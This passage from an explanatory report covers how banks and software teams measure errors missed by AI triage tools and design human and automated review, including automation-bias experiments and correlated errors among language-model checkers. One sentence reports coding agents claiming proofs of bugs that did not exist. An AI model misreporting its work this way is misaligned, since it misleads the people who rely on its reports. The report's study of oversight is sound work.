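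Even 1,200 reviews give only a rough estimate of the miss rate. A sample of that size would contain about three of the 20 cases. An investigator who found three would estimate a total of 21, but the data would be consistent with any total from about 6 to 60.

If the bank pools four monthly samples of 300, it has a 94% chance of catching at least one real case, provided that neither the tool nor the bank's customers change much. But by then the tool would have closed about 80 real cases, and the bank has to start counting again whenever the vendor updates the model.

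These figures also hold only if investigators recognise every real case they see. If they recognise 70%, the bank needs about 1,700 reviews to have the same 95% chance.

### A triage system that closed too much

The OCC (2026) announced a consent order on 21 May against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, whose payment-processing business had grown quickly since 2020. According to the OCC, faults in the "logic, data, and methodology" of the bank's automated triage system made it close alerts that it should have escalated, so that it auto-closed "a very high percentage of all ingested alerts". The findings do not give the percentage or describe the system as AI. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and a spokesperson said remediation was "well underway", according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com told to fix AML program*.

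A high closure rate is not a fault in itself. The tool in the example closes 82% of alerts, but a perfect one would close 96%. A closure rate can prompt questions, but reviewing the closed alerts is the only way to find out how many were real.

The OCC found that Community Federal's internal auditor, whose job included testing the programme, had failed to include high-risk areas in the audit work and test them effectively. The order requires an outside consultant to review past activity, decide whether the bank should have filed more suspicious activity reports, and check the accuracy of those it did file. A review like this checks much the same things as regular sampling, but it starts after any missed reports are already late.

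### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

A bank can improve its chance of finding a missed case without reviewing more alerts by dividing the closed alerts into groups and drawing more from the riskier ones. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*. Suppose that 1,516 of the closed alerts concern international payments and contain 15 of the missed cases, while the other 7,000 concern domestic payments and contain five. If the bank reviews 200 international alerts and 100 domestic ones, its chance of finding at least one missed case rises from 51% to 89%.

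The bank must then weight the results. Each international alert in the sample represents about 7.6 closed alerts, and each domestic one represents 70. If investigators find two missed cases among the international alerts and none among the domestic ones, the estimate is about 15 missed cases. Applying the unweighted rate of two in 300 to all 8,516 alerts would give an estimate of 57.

The conclusion about domestic payments is weaker as a result. If a sample of 100 contains no missed cases, the ceiling is 3%, or about 210 missed cases. The bank should still sample that group, because its belief that domestic alerts are safer may be wrong, and it can only find out by checking them. If the bank groups alerts by the triage tool's own confidence, it should likewise check a random sample of the most confident closures, since a tool that has never learned to recognise a pattern may close alerts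 showing that pattern with high confidence.

### Planting cases with known answers

The bank can also estimate the miss rate by planting cases that the triage tool should catch. Its testers might take old cases that the bank reported, change the names, dates and amounts, and run them through a copy of the tool. If the tool closes 5 of 100, the estimated miss rate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 2% to 11%.

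The bank can use that rate to estimate how many real cases the tool closed. Analysts have already found 380 real cases among the alerts the tool left open. If those were 95% of the real cases that reached the tool, there were 400 altogether, and the tool closed 20. The range of 2% to 11% corresponds to roughly 6 to 48 closed cases, which is slightly narrower than the range from 1,200 random reviews and takes much less work to get.

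The estimate is reliable only if the planted cases resemble real ones. Testers tend to plant the kinds of laundering they know about, and the tool's developers probably read the same published examples. A tool that catches 95% of textbook cases may catch far fewer of the other kinds. Small mistakes in constructing the planted cases also affect the estimate, as the wrong-date errors in Huyut's sanctions test showed.

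Planting cases after the detector has run tests only the triage tool. Planting them as raw transactions also tests the detector, including its ability to find cases like the 100 it never flagged. Testers should also plant innocent look-alikes, such as the retired teacher's inheritance, or a tool that escalates everything will score well. The bank has to keep a list of the planted items so that nobody reports an invented customer to the authorities or trains a model on one.

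### Testing just below the alert threshold

Random sampling does not work well on transactions that the detector never flagged. Only about one in 9,900 is suspicious, so the bank would need to review about 29,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding one. *Below-threshold testing* narrows the search to transactions that nearly triggered an alert.

Suppose the detector scores transactions from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70. The bank investigates 300 of the 2,000 transactions that scored between 65 and 69. If 30 of the 100 missed cases are in that band, the sample should turn up four or five of them, a yield of 1.5%. This yield is best compared with the yield from alerts that scored just above 70, because very high scores raise the average across all alerts. If the two yields are about the same, the threshold separates transactions that deserve equal attention. If the yield is higher below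 the threshold, the score is ranking risk in the wrong order.

The bank should decide in advance what yield would make it lower the threshold. Merrill Lynch, a US brokerage, ran analyses of this kind and left its threshold unchanged for years. Its parent, Bank of America, used software called Event Processor, which grouped alerts and gave each group a risk score. Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026) reports that, from at least April 2020, Merrill's analyses showed that some lower-scoring groups would have led to suspicious activity reports. Some of those groups had higher estimated yields than groups above the threshold, according to the compliance-training company VinciWorks.

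Merrill and its parent did not change the threshold until December 2023. The US securities regulator, the SEC, found that Merrill had failed to file many reports because it had not investigated these groups. The unreported activity involved hundreds of millions of dollars. In June 2026, Merrill agreed to pay $7.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. This was the firm's third SEC settlement over unfiled reports since 2017.

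### The Bank of America penalties

In October 2026, US authorities penalised Bank of America itself over the same software, along with many other failings. FinCEN set a $1.2 billion penalty. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) explains that the OCC's $750 million penalty counts towards that sum. OFAC announced a separate sanctions settlement of $11.6 million. Unlike Merrill, the bank admitted in FinCEN's order that it had wilfully broken the Bank Secrecy Act.

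Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a legal analysis of the orders, describes the bank's tests of Event Processor, software that opened a case when a customer's alerts reached 20 points within 13 months. The bank had originally chosen the 20-point threshold by "stakeholder judgment", and the software gave some high-risk factors only one point. In the tests, between 38% and 45% of the groups that scored just below 20 led to a suspicious activity report when investigated. The comparable yield in the invented bank was 1.5%.

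In 2023 the bank's head of global financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps in the system. The second test found that Event Processor was "working as intended". The bank lowered the threshold in December 2023, and a look-back then identified nearly 8,900 missed reports covering almost $4 billion of activity. That activity was suspicious, which does not establish that the customers committed crimes.

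The OCC's order adds another measure, the share of captured suspicious activity that never reaches an investigator. That share was between 18% and 44% from 2019 to 2023, according to *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* (Crowley and Priamursky, 2026). In 2024, another 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned. A bank that measures only the precision of its completed investigations would miss both problems.

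Crowley and Priamursky, lawyers who advise investment funds on AI, say it is unclear whether Bank of America used AI. The systems they describe followed fixed rules. They argue that AI tools carry greater risks because their reasoning is harder to validate. That argument is reasonable, but this case is not evidence for it, because the bank's tests had found the fault in readable rules and managers did not act on the results.

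FinCEN also found that, for several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries had prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. Legal 500 treats a high share as a warning that a bank's own monitoring is weak. The same information can provide a rough check on recall. Suppose police inquiries lead the invented bank to report 50 customers in a year, and its own system had already escalated 30 of them. Recall for that group is 60%, well below the 76% in the example. The group is not typical, since it covers only crimes that the police already had some reason to look into, but it is valuable because the bank's own systems did not choose it.

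### Why past closures are poor labels

A cheaper way to test a new triage tool is to run it on last year's alerts and compare its decisions with the recorded ones. In the example, the database lists all 8,516 closed alerts as harmless, including the 20 real cases. A new tool that closes those 20 again is marked correct, while a better tool that flags them is marked as raising 20 false alarms. The test therefore favours the tool that repeats the old mistakes, and the bank may reject the better one.

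Closures by people have the same weakness, though they reflect somebody's judgement of the file. Crowley and Priamursky describe a Bank of America system that automatically released payments whose alerts matched criteria an analyst had once cleared as a false positive. After a mistaken clearance, the system could therefore keep releasing similar payments, with no written explanation for anyone to question.

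The random sample of closed alerts can supply better labels, because an investigator has reviewed each one in full. The bank can keep these alerts out of the training data and use them as a permanent test set. Over a year, 300 reviews a month would produce 3,600 labelled closures. At the example's miss rate, only eight or nine would be real cases, so the bank would still need planted cases to compare two tools on recall.

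Reports are imperfect labels too. The 38–45% yield just below Bank of America's threshold is the share of investigations that ended in a report, so it depends on how readily investigators file. A bank that reports defensively will get a higher yield from the same customers.

### When another review is worth its cost

No bank can review everything, so it needs a way to decide which closed alerts deserve another look. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of reviewing it and *L* the loss from missing a real case. Reviewing costs *C* every time. Leaving the alert closed costs nothing if it is false and *L* if it is real, which averages *p* × *L*. Reviewing is cheaper when

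*p* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C* ÷ *L*.

If a reviewer recognises only a fraction *s* of real cases, the break-even probability rises to *C* ÷ (*s* × *L*), because reviewing a real case does not always catch it.

Suppose a review costs $40 and a missed case costs $20,000. A review then breaks even when an alert has a 0.2% chance of being real. Of all 8,516 closed alerts, 0.23% are real, so it would pay to review every one. Doing so would cost about $341,000 and prevent $400,000 in losses.

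The bank gets a better answer by looking at the two groups separately. Among international alerts, 1% are real, and reviewing them all costs about $61,000 and prevents losses of $300,000. Among domestic alerts, only 0.07% are real, and reviewing them all would cost $280,000 and prevent losses of $100,000. The bank should review the international alerts and leave the domestic ones closed, apart from the sample.

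That conclusion depends on the $20,000, which is a guess. It can help to work out the break-even cost instead. Leaving the domestic alerts closed makes sense only if a missed case costs less than $56,000. Managers can debate whether that is realistic more easily than a probability of 0.07%.

The probability is also uncertain. A clean sample of 100 domestic alerts is consistent with a rate as high as 3%, which is 15 times the break-even probability of 0.2%. To show that the rate is below break-even, the bank would need about 1,500 clean reviews. A few dozen checks are therefore too few to justify closing a whole category of alerts.

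### Why the duty to report limits this calculation

The formula treats a missed case as a loss that the bank may choose to bear, which is fair for a bad loan or a refunded payment. That assumption doesn't fit the duty to report suspicious activity, because the law makes no exception for reports that cost more than they are worth. A bank can use the formula to decide which alerts to examine first, how many to sample and where to set the threshold for automatic closure, but not to justify leaving a case unreported once the facts give grounds for suspicion.

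The loss, *L*, is also hard to estimate fairly. Much of the harm from money laundering falls on fraud victims and others outside the bank, so a bank that counts only its own losses will set *L* too low. Adding the expected fine does not solve this, because a bank that thinks it is unlikely to be caught will calculate a small expected fine and conclude that breaking the law would cost it little.

Bank of America's new settings would have added about 16,000 investigations a month and required 750 more employees, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). That is about 21 investigations per person per month, or one each working day. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs, and that its managers had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem. When the bank adjusted its risk weights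 in 2021, it presented the change as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports.

Regulators had objected to similar reasoning before. Manatt's *BSA AML Failures Prove Costly* describes a Minneapolis bank that limited its alerts to the number its staff could handle, knew it was missing many suspicious transactions, and concealed the practice from the OCC. The bank agreed to pay $613 million.

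None of this means that a bank must catch everything. VinciWorks points out that some suspicious activity will fall below the threshold in any risk-based system, and Legal 500 lists the lack of an objective tolerance for missed cases among Bank of America's faults. A defensible tolerance also permits some misses, but it differs from the criticised "permissible" losses in how the bank sets the number and what it does next. The bank bases the tolerance on risk and writes it down before testing, along with the result that would force a change. Whoever is responsible for the threshold then has to act on that result, even if the team is short of staff.

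A tolerance for missed cases also applies only to cases the bank hasn't found. Suppose the invented bank accepts that its tool will close up to 5% of real alerts. If a reviewer finds one of those closed alerts in the monthly sample, the bank still has to reopen the case and report it if it meets the legal standard.

### What software teams learn from later discoveries

A software team does not know how many flaws its code contains, but other people keep searching the same code and often publish what they find. Each newly published flaw in code that a tool has already scanned is a known miss. For example, when Claude Mythos Preview scanned curl in May 2026, the maintainers confirmed one vulnerability. The next release, on 24 June, fixed 18, the most in any curl release, according to AISLE (2026), a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws. AISLE reported six of the 18. One had been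 in curl since March 2001, so it was almost certainly in the code that Mythos scanned.

The count does not give the scan's recall. AISLE credits one of the 18 to researchers who used Anthropic's models, and this may be the Mythos finding. Some of the others may have entered the code after the scan or been in code it did not cover. The news about Mythos prompted many more people to examine curl, so the count compares a single scan with weeks of work by several groups. AISLE presents the result as evidence that its system can outperform larger models, but it does not compare how much time or money each group spent.

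Searching continued after the May scan. Stenberg reports in *Actual curl rewrites in rust* that by November the maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl during 2026. Some of those date from before May, but the scan's result still could not show that curl had only one flaw left. Anthropic's 94.2% figure has the same limit because it leaves out every flaw that the company's models missed.

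A firm can measure its own tools in this way if it keeps the full output of every scan and the version of the code scanned. When someone later publishes a flaw in that code, an engineer checks whether the tool produced a candidate for it. If it didn't, the detector missed the flaw. If it did and somebody closed the candidate, triage failed. In the bank example, the detector missed the 100 suspicious transactions it never flagged, and triage failed on the 20 alerts that the AI tool closed. The two problems need different fixes, because a better scanner does not stop a team from closing valid candidates.

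A firm that does not want to wait can estimate how many flaws it has missed by running two tools and comparing their results. Suppose the first finds 20 real flaws, the second finds 15, and five appear in both lists. The second tool found a quarter of the first tool's flaws. If it also finds about a quarter of all flaws, the code contains roughly 60, and 30 remain undiscovered. This method, which ecologists use to count fish, assumes that the tools find flaws independently. Two language models will probably find many of the same easy flaws and miss the same difficult ones, so the true total is likely to be higher.

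### The cost of false and true findings

The best-known figures on false alarms in software concern older, rule-based scanners. In 2025, the vendor Ghost Security ran such scanners on nearly 3,000 open-source projects, looking for three types of flaw. Help Net Security's *91% noise* reports that only 180 of the 2,116 flagged issues were real, a precision of 8.5%. The worst result was for command injection (a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on a server) in Python programs that use the Flask web framework, where six of 1,166 flagged issues were real.

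Ghost estimates that manually reviewing a result takes about ten minutes. Reading all the Flask results would therefore take 194 hours, or 32 hours for each real flaw. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, that is about $3,200 per flaw, and a missed command injection could easily cost more. By the break-even rule, reading a list that is 99.5% wrong may be worthwhile when no cheaper filter is available.

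Ghost used a language model as such a filter, with people making the final decisions, and reports saving more than 350 hours. Reviewing all 2,116 issues by hand would take 353 hours, so the claimed saving appears to leave out the time people spent on those decisions. Help Net Security does not report how many real flaws the model filtered out. A firm that adopts this kind of filter should sample the discarded issues, just as a bank should sample its closed alerts.

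Better filters do not reduce the work that real findings create. If each of Ghost's 180 real flaws took two days to fix, repairs would take 360 working days, compared with about 44 for reviewing every flagged issue. ITPro's *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said it had added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 people already working in that area to help with patching after AI models such as Mythos found flaws. The contractors started in the second quarter of 2026 and were still there in October.

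Cybernews' *Bank of America hires 1,000 contractors to fix flaws found by Mythos* (2026) notes that Moynihan did not disclose how serious the flaws were. The bank spent more than a couple of hundred million dollars in the third quarter on software repairs and anti-laundering compliance together, so the cost of the patching alone is unknown. Moynihan expects that cost to fall as the bank works through the backlog. It may, but curl's maintainers were still confirming new vulnerabilities six months after the Mythos scan, and each one means another update for firms that use curl.

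## Designing human and automated review that catches errors

Samples and planted cases show how many errors get past review. To reduce that number, a firm has to change the review itself, including what reviewers see first, how much time they have, and what a second checker looks at.

### How a human check becomes a formality

Suppose the bank in the million-transaction example now has its AI tool recommend closing alerts instead of closing them itself, and four analysts approve or reject all 8,516 recommendations each month. Each analyst gets about 106 a day, which leaves four and a half minutes per alert, although a full review takes half an hour. Only 20 of the recommendations are wrong, so each analyst sees a real case about once a week. An analyst who approved everything unread would be right 99.8% of the time.

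Real cases are harder to notice when they are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when half did. They also decided faster that nothing was there. Real cases make up far less than 2% of the bank's queue.

The analyst also reads a fluent explanation of why the payments are innocent before opening any record, and may then look only for facts that fit the explanation. Approving it takes one click, while rejecting it takes half an hour and a written case. If the manager judges analysts by how many alerts they close, a careful analyst looks slow. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who work with AI tools described checking less when they were in a hurry or the stakes seemed low, and almost every alert in a queue like this seems low-stakes.

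A more accurate tool can make people less careful. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, participants checked boxes that a mock model had drawn around letters. As the model improved, they did better overall but accepted more of the boxes it had put around the wrong letter.

### Automation bias in experiments

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system has not flagged.

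Microsoft ran the experiment closest to alert review, testing its own product. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (messages that try to trick people into giving up passwords or money). One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, while a control group of 52 saw neither.

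The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one malicious email with a false "not malicious" verdict and an explanation taken from a harmless email of the same type. Analysts who saw the verdict missed the malicious email 46% of the time (roughly 26 of 56 analysts), compared with 17% in the control group (roughly 9 of 52). Bono had told the first group that about 5% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were wrong, so a general warning did not prevent the misses. The agent had also put the emails it considered malicious at the front of the queue, and the position of the mislabelled email may have contributed to the misses.

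False alarms influenced analysts much less. When the agent called a harmless email malicious, 54% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, and 48% of the control group made the same mistake unaided. The difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Bono concludes that the agent should close the emails it considers harmless, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. Analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent flagged would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. But when the agent wrongly called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw that verdict still caught the email 54% of the time, and nobody would catch it under automatic closure. A firm that follows Bono's advice therefore needs to have people check a sample of the closed emails.

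Some types of error are much harder for reviewers to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check emissions figures for ten tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had written them and planted the mistakes. The workers corrected 82% of errors such as a changed digit and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could spot only by applying a definition. The equivalent in a bank would be an analyst who notices a wrong deposit total but accepts a wrong claim that the deposits amount to structuring.

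### How much experts defer to AI

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The system suggested the wrong category for 12 of the last 40 images. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

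*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a newer study of pathologists, found a smaller effect. The pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the 7% understates how often wrong advice misled them. Correct advice led them to fix only 29 mistaken judgements. Under time pressure, they did not defer to the AI more often, but their errors were larger when they did.

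*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was weaker when experts did a task from their own job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that participants from both the general public and the US Military Academy rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A firm that only teaches its analysts to distrust the tool will therefore lose correct findings.

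There is little direct evidence on anti-money-laundering analysts. In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred one style of AI explanation to another, but their ratings do not show whether either style would help them notice a wrong explanation.

### Judging the evidence before seeing the verdict

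An analyst who records a view before seeing the AI's recommendation cannot have based that view on it. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) therefore argues for working on a problem before consulting the AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews experiments in which people had to commit to a judgement before seeing the AI's, or had to wait to see it. These measures reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. Explanations helped only when checking them took less effort than doing the task.

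The remedy does not always work. The same review cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. Three such measures failed to reduce the AI's influence on those judgements. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also made their own estimates first, and some still abandoned correct ones.

Judging first also uses up much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. As a compromise, the AI can collect the evidence while the analyst decides. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security team whose AI companion gathers data from several systems and drafts a report, but leaves the verdict to the analyst. A draft can still bias the analyst, so a bank could show only the collected records until the analyst enters a provisional decision. The café analyst would then have looked at the deposits before reading the word "structuring". This design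 is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it in a bank.

### Asking for a reason to agree as well as to disagree

Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while the others only had to click "incorrect". The extra work led people to make fewer corrections, so more of the AI's errors went uncorrected. It also stopped some people from changing figures that were right, and overall accuracy hardly changed (68% with the requirement and 66% without). The requirement is a poor choice for compliance work, where a missed case usually does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

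Many review systems ask for a written reason only when the analyst overrides the AI. A firm can make the effort of agreeing and overriding more equal by asking for a short reason in both cases and requiring each reason to name a record. "Permit dates and supplier payments match the extra cash" would pass, but "agree with AI assessment" would not. This recommendation is based on the experiment, which did not test equal effort.

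Some researchers have tested a stronger version, in which the reviewer has to say why the AI might be wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work in which this reduced overreliance, although people found the most effective measures frustrating. A bank might require this only for its riskiest alerts.

Reviewers' opinions of a new design are a poor guide to whether it works. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) built a display that showed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The three analysts who use OCBC's AI narratives told Zhang and colleagues that triage takes less mental effort. They may be skipping pointless work or necessary checks,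 and the bank would need to plant errors to find out which.

### Second reviews of a random share

In a random second review, another analyst repeats a small share of decisions, including ones that looked easy. The second analyst should not see the first decision, because reviewers may be even less likely to overturn a colleague's mistake than an AI's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that the odds of a second radiologist overturning a wrong first opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from a person.

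People may also try less hard when they know they are not the only check. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, an experiment with rare targets, first inspectors spent 8.9 seconds on each image and second inspectors spent 7.0. These times measure effort, not how many targets the second inspectors missed.

A simulation of food-benefit payments in the US shows why the sample should include cases the AI did not flag. In *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), reviewers either checked only the AI's flags or combined those checks with ordinary reviews. When the AI detected 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions met their target for payment errors with AI-only review, and 25 met it with the combination. The combination did better even when the AI detected all of those errors, with 27 jurisdictions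 meeting the target compared with 21. For a bank, the sample sizes worked out earlier for closed alerts also apply.

### Planting errors in the review queue

Airports have long used planted cases to test their screeners. Software adds pictures of guns or explosives to X-rays of real luggage, and screeners get immediate feedback after spotting one. Those whose results fall below a set standard must retrain. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports four experiments on whether planted cases also help people find real but rare targets, and they did. The experiments used images, so it is still an assumption that planted cases would help people reading case files.

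A bank can test its reviewers by planting files in which a plausible AI summary recommends the wrong outcome. If some analysts see the summary and others see only the records, the difference between their miss rates measures automation bias, as it did in Bono's experiment. The bank should tell analysts right away when they miss a planted error.

Planted errors can be too easy to catch. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of the planted images used at airports look unrealistic, which may make them less useful. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks on software that answers questions from a database. The checks stopped at least 70% of each kind of planted error, but only 43.7% of the model's own wrong answers. The best planted errors for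 a bank are therefore ones its own tool has made, such as the misread courier date in the café case, with the customer details changed.

### Daily load and rotation

A firm can set the number of alerts an analyst reviews per day by starting from how long a proper review takes, since research does not supply a safe number. If each review takes half an hour, an analyst can complete 12 in six hours, so a quota of 106 means that analysts will do less than a full review. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found 608 indexed studies on how attention declines during monitoring, but only four took place in real workplaces. In one of the four, radar operators got worse after 30 to 45 minutes, while another found no decline among 16 operators. The firm can then check its own analysts by comparing how many planted errors they catch early and late in a shift.

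Targets need to change along with the quota. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that people face no career penalty for overriding an AI, even where managers measure throughput. Paying for accuracy is not an obvious substitute. Beck and colleagues offered half their participants a bonus for being in the most accurate 10%, and it made no meaningful difference. The bonus was only £0.75, so a larger one might have worked.

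Rotation moves analysts between AI-assisted and unaided review, mainly to maintain their skills. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of clinics that introduced AI assistance for some colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or effort might explain some of the drop.

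Other industries require regular practice. A US reactor operator, for example, must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter to keep an active licence. A bank could similarly have each analyst investigate a few alerts a month from the raw records. Gan and Gan point out that no existing evidence isolates the effect of such practice on later checking, so rotating analysts through manual investigation is still only a recommendation for compliance teams.

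### Two reviewers who miss the same errors

Suppose 1,000 AI summaries each contain one error, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of the errors. The first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, the second catches 90 of those 100, leaving 10 errors, or 1% of the total, undetected. If both reviewers always miss the same errors, the second catches none of the 100.

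Real reviewers fall between these extremes. If *m* is the share that each reviewer misses and φ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

*m*² + φ × *m* × (1 − *m*).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models. With that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would both miss the same 4.5%, or 45 of the 1,000 errors. The models Kohli tested were wrong far more than 10% of the time, so this only illustrates the size of the effect.

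A firm can measure the overlap directly by giving both reviewers the same 200 planted errors to check separately. If each misses 20 and their misses are independent, they would have about two misses in common. Nine in common would correspond to the 4.5% rate. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) recommends judging people and AI systems by what they detect together.

A person and a model can also make the same mistakes when neither has determined the other's answer. In *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*, people and AI tools checked the customers of companies that make DNA to order. Misapplied criteria accounted for 35% of the human errors examined and about 40% of the AI errors, though the human figure is based on only 17 errors. If a firm's reviewers and its model misread the same rule, rewriting the rule will probably help more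 than adding another reviewer.

### Correlated errors among language models

Firms often use one language model to check another, and sometimes let several vote. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how often models make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second set with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from different companies. Switching to a newer or better checker may therefore not make the check more independent.

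Kohli gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The nine models reached 72.0% by majority vote, and the best single model reached 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, and when all nine gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time.

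Kohli expresses the overlap as a number of effective votes. For *k* models with average correlation φ, it is

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

Nine models with a correlation (φ) of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar models cannot raise that total above 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other models were worth 3.51 independent ones, and that using different model families, prompts or training seeds did not remove the overlap.

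*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) seems to contradict this. Researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the errors that different models caught were "surprisingly uncorrelated". This may be partly because searching for errors is a different task from answering a set question. Pooling models' results can also help a search in a way that it does not help a vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

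It therefore makes sense to run several models to look for candidates and to check everything any of them finds. This raises recall but also produces more false alarms. Treating the models' agreement as confirmation makes much less sense. Ten reviewers unanimously accepted the false padding oracle.

### When a second model is a useful checker

A second check is most useful when it uses evidence that the first model did not. A model that only rereads a report can detect a contradiction or a missing step, but it cannot verify that a quoted remark was made.

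| Check | What it examines | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| A second model reads the first model's report | The same text | A false statement that sounds plausible |
| A second model reads the code or account records without the report | The original evidence | A fact that both models misread |
| A program compares the cited amounts and dates with the records | The original records, by a fixed rule | An ambiguous entry, such as the café's "06/05/2026" |
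| Software runs a test case on the real program | How the program behaves | A flaw that appears only under other conditions |

The database study compared fixed-rule checks with checks by a model acting as judge. Each of the four fixed rules stopped every planted error of the kind it was designed for, while the model-based checks stopped 70–90% of theirs. The system also held back at least a third of the correct answers, so a firm needs to count false alarms too.

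A second model can still help prepare a test. It can write the input that should crash a program, or find the record that should support a sentence. Ordinary software or a person should then decide whether the test passed, because Zhao and colleagues' coding agents often reported proofs of bugs that did not exist.

A test result also should not count as one vote among many. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) replaced one of seven model judges with a signal from a verification step. This improved accuracy only where the vote was close, because one vote cannot overturn a large majority, and only 199 of the panel's 569 errors in the main experiment were on close votes. A firm can avoid this limit by letting a failed check of a cited record block the summary, however many models approve it. A failed attempt to reproduce a software flaw is weaker evidence, so the report should go to an engineer.

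Firms should also test whether a checker wrongly flags correct work. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) tested 27 models on vulnerable code and on code whose flaws had been patched. GPT-5.5 was the best at locating flaws but was comparatively prone to reporting them in patched code. Some weak models raised few false alarms because they did not engage with the task. A firm that tests its checker only on bad reports would miss both problems.

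### Signs of failing review

A firm can look for most of these signs in its existing logs:

- **Reviewers agree with the AI more often than it is right.** Suppose an audit of a random sample suggests that 4% of 2,000 recommendations are wrong, which is 80 errors. If reviewers reversed only six, they caught at most 7.5% of them.
- **Reviews are too short for the file.** Nobody can check three documents and 60 transactions in 40 seconds.
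- **Reviewers decide without opening the original records,** or their reasons repeat the wording of the AI summary.
- **Only outsiders find the mistakes.** Reversals come from auditors, customers or the police, and almost never from the reviewers.
- **Second reviewers never disagree with first reviewers,** even on cases that a later audit finds difficult.
- **Approvals surge just before a deadline,** while the mix of cases stays the same.

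None of these is conclusive alone. An agreement rate of 99% may be right for a tool that is 99% accurate. Normal review times don't rule out poor review either. In Bono's experiment, analysts with the agent missed the planted malicious email far more often than the control group, even though their average time per email was similar (50.5 seconds against 56.9, a difference that could be chance). *Looks Fine to Me* likewise found no single behaviour that reliably separated good oversight from bad.

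Planting errors tests reviewers more directly, because the firm knows what they should have found. If one analyst misses far more than the others, training may help. If nearly everyone misses them, the firm should first look at the quota, the order in which evidence appears on screen, and the extra work a rejection creates.

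## Who should own the judgement

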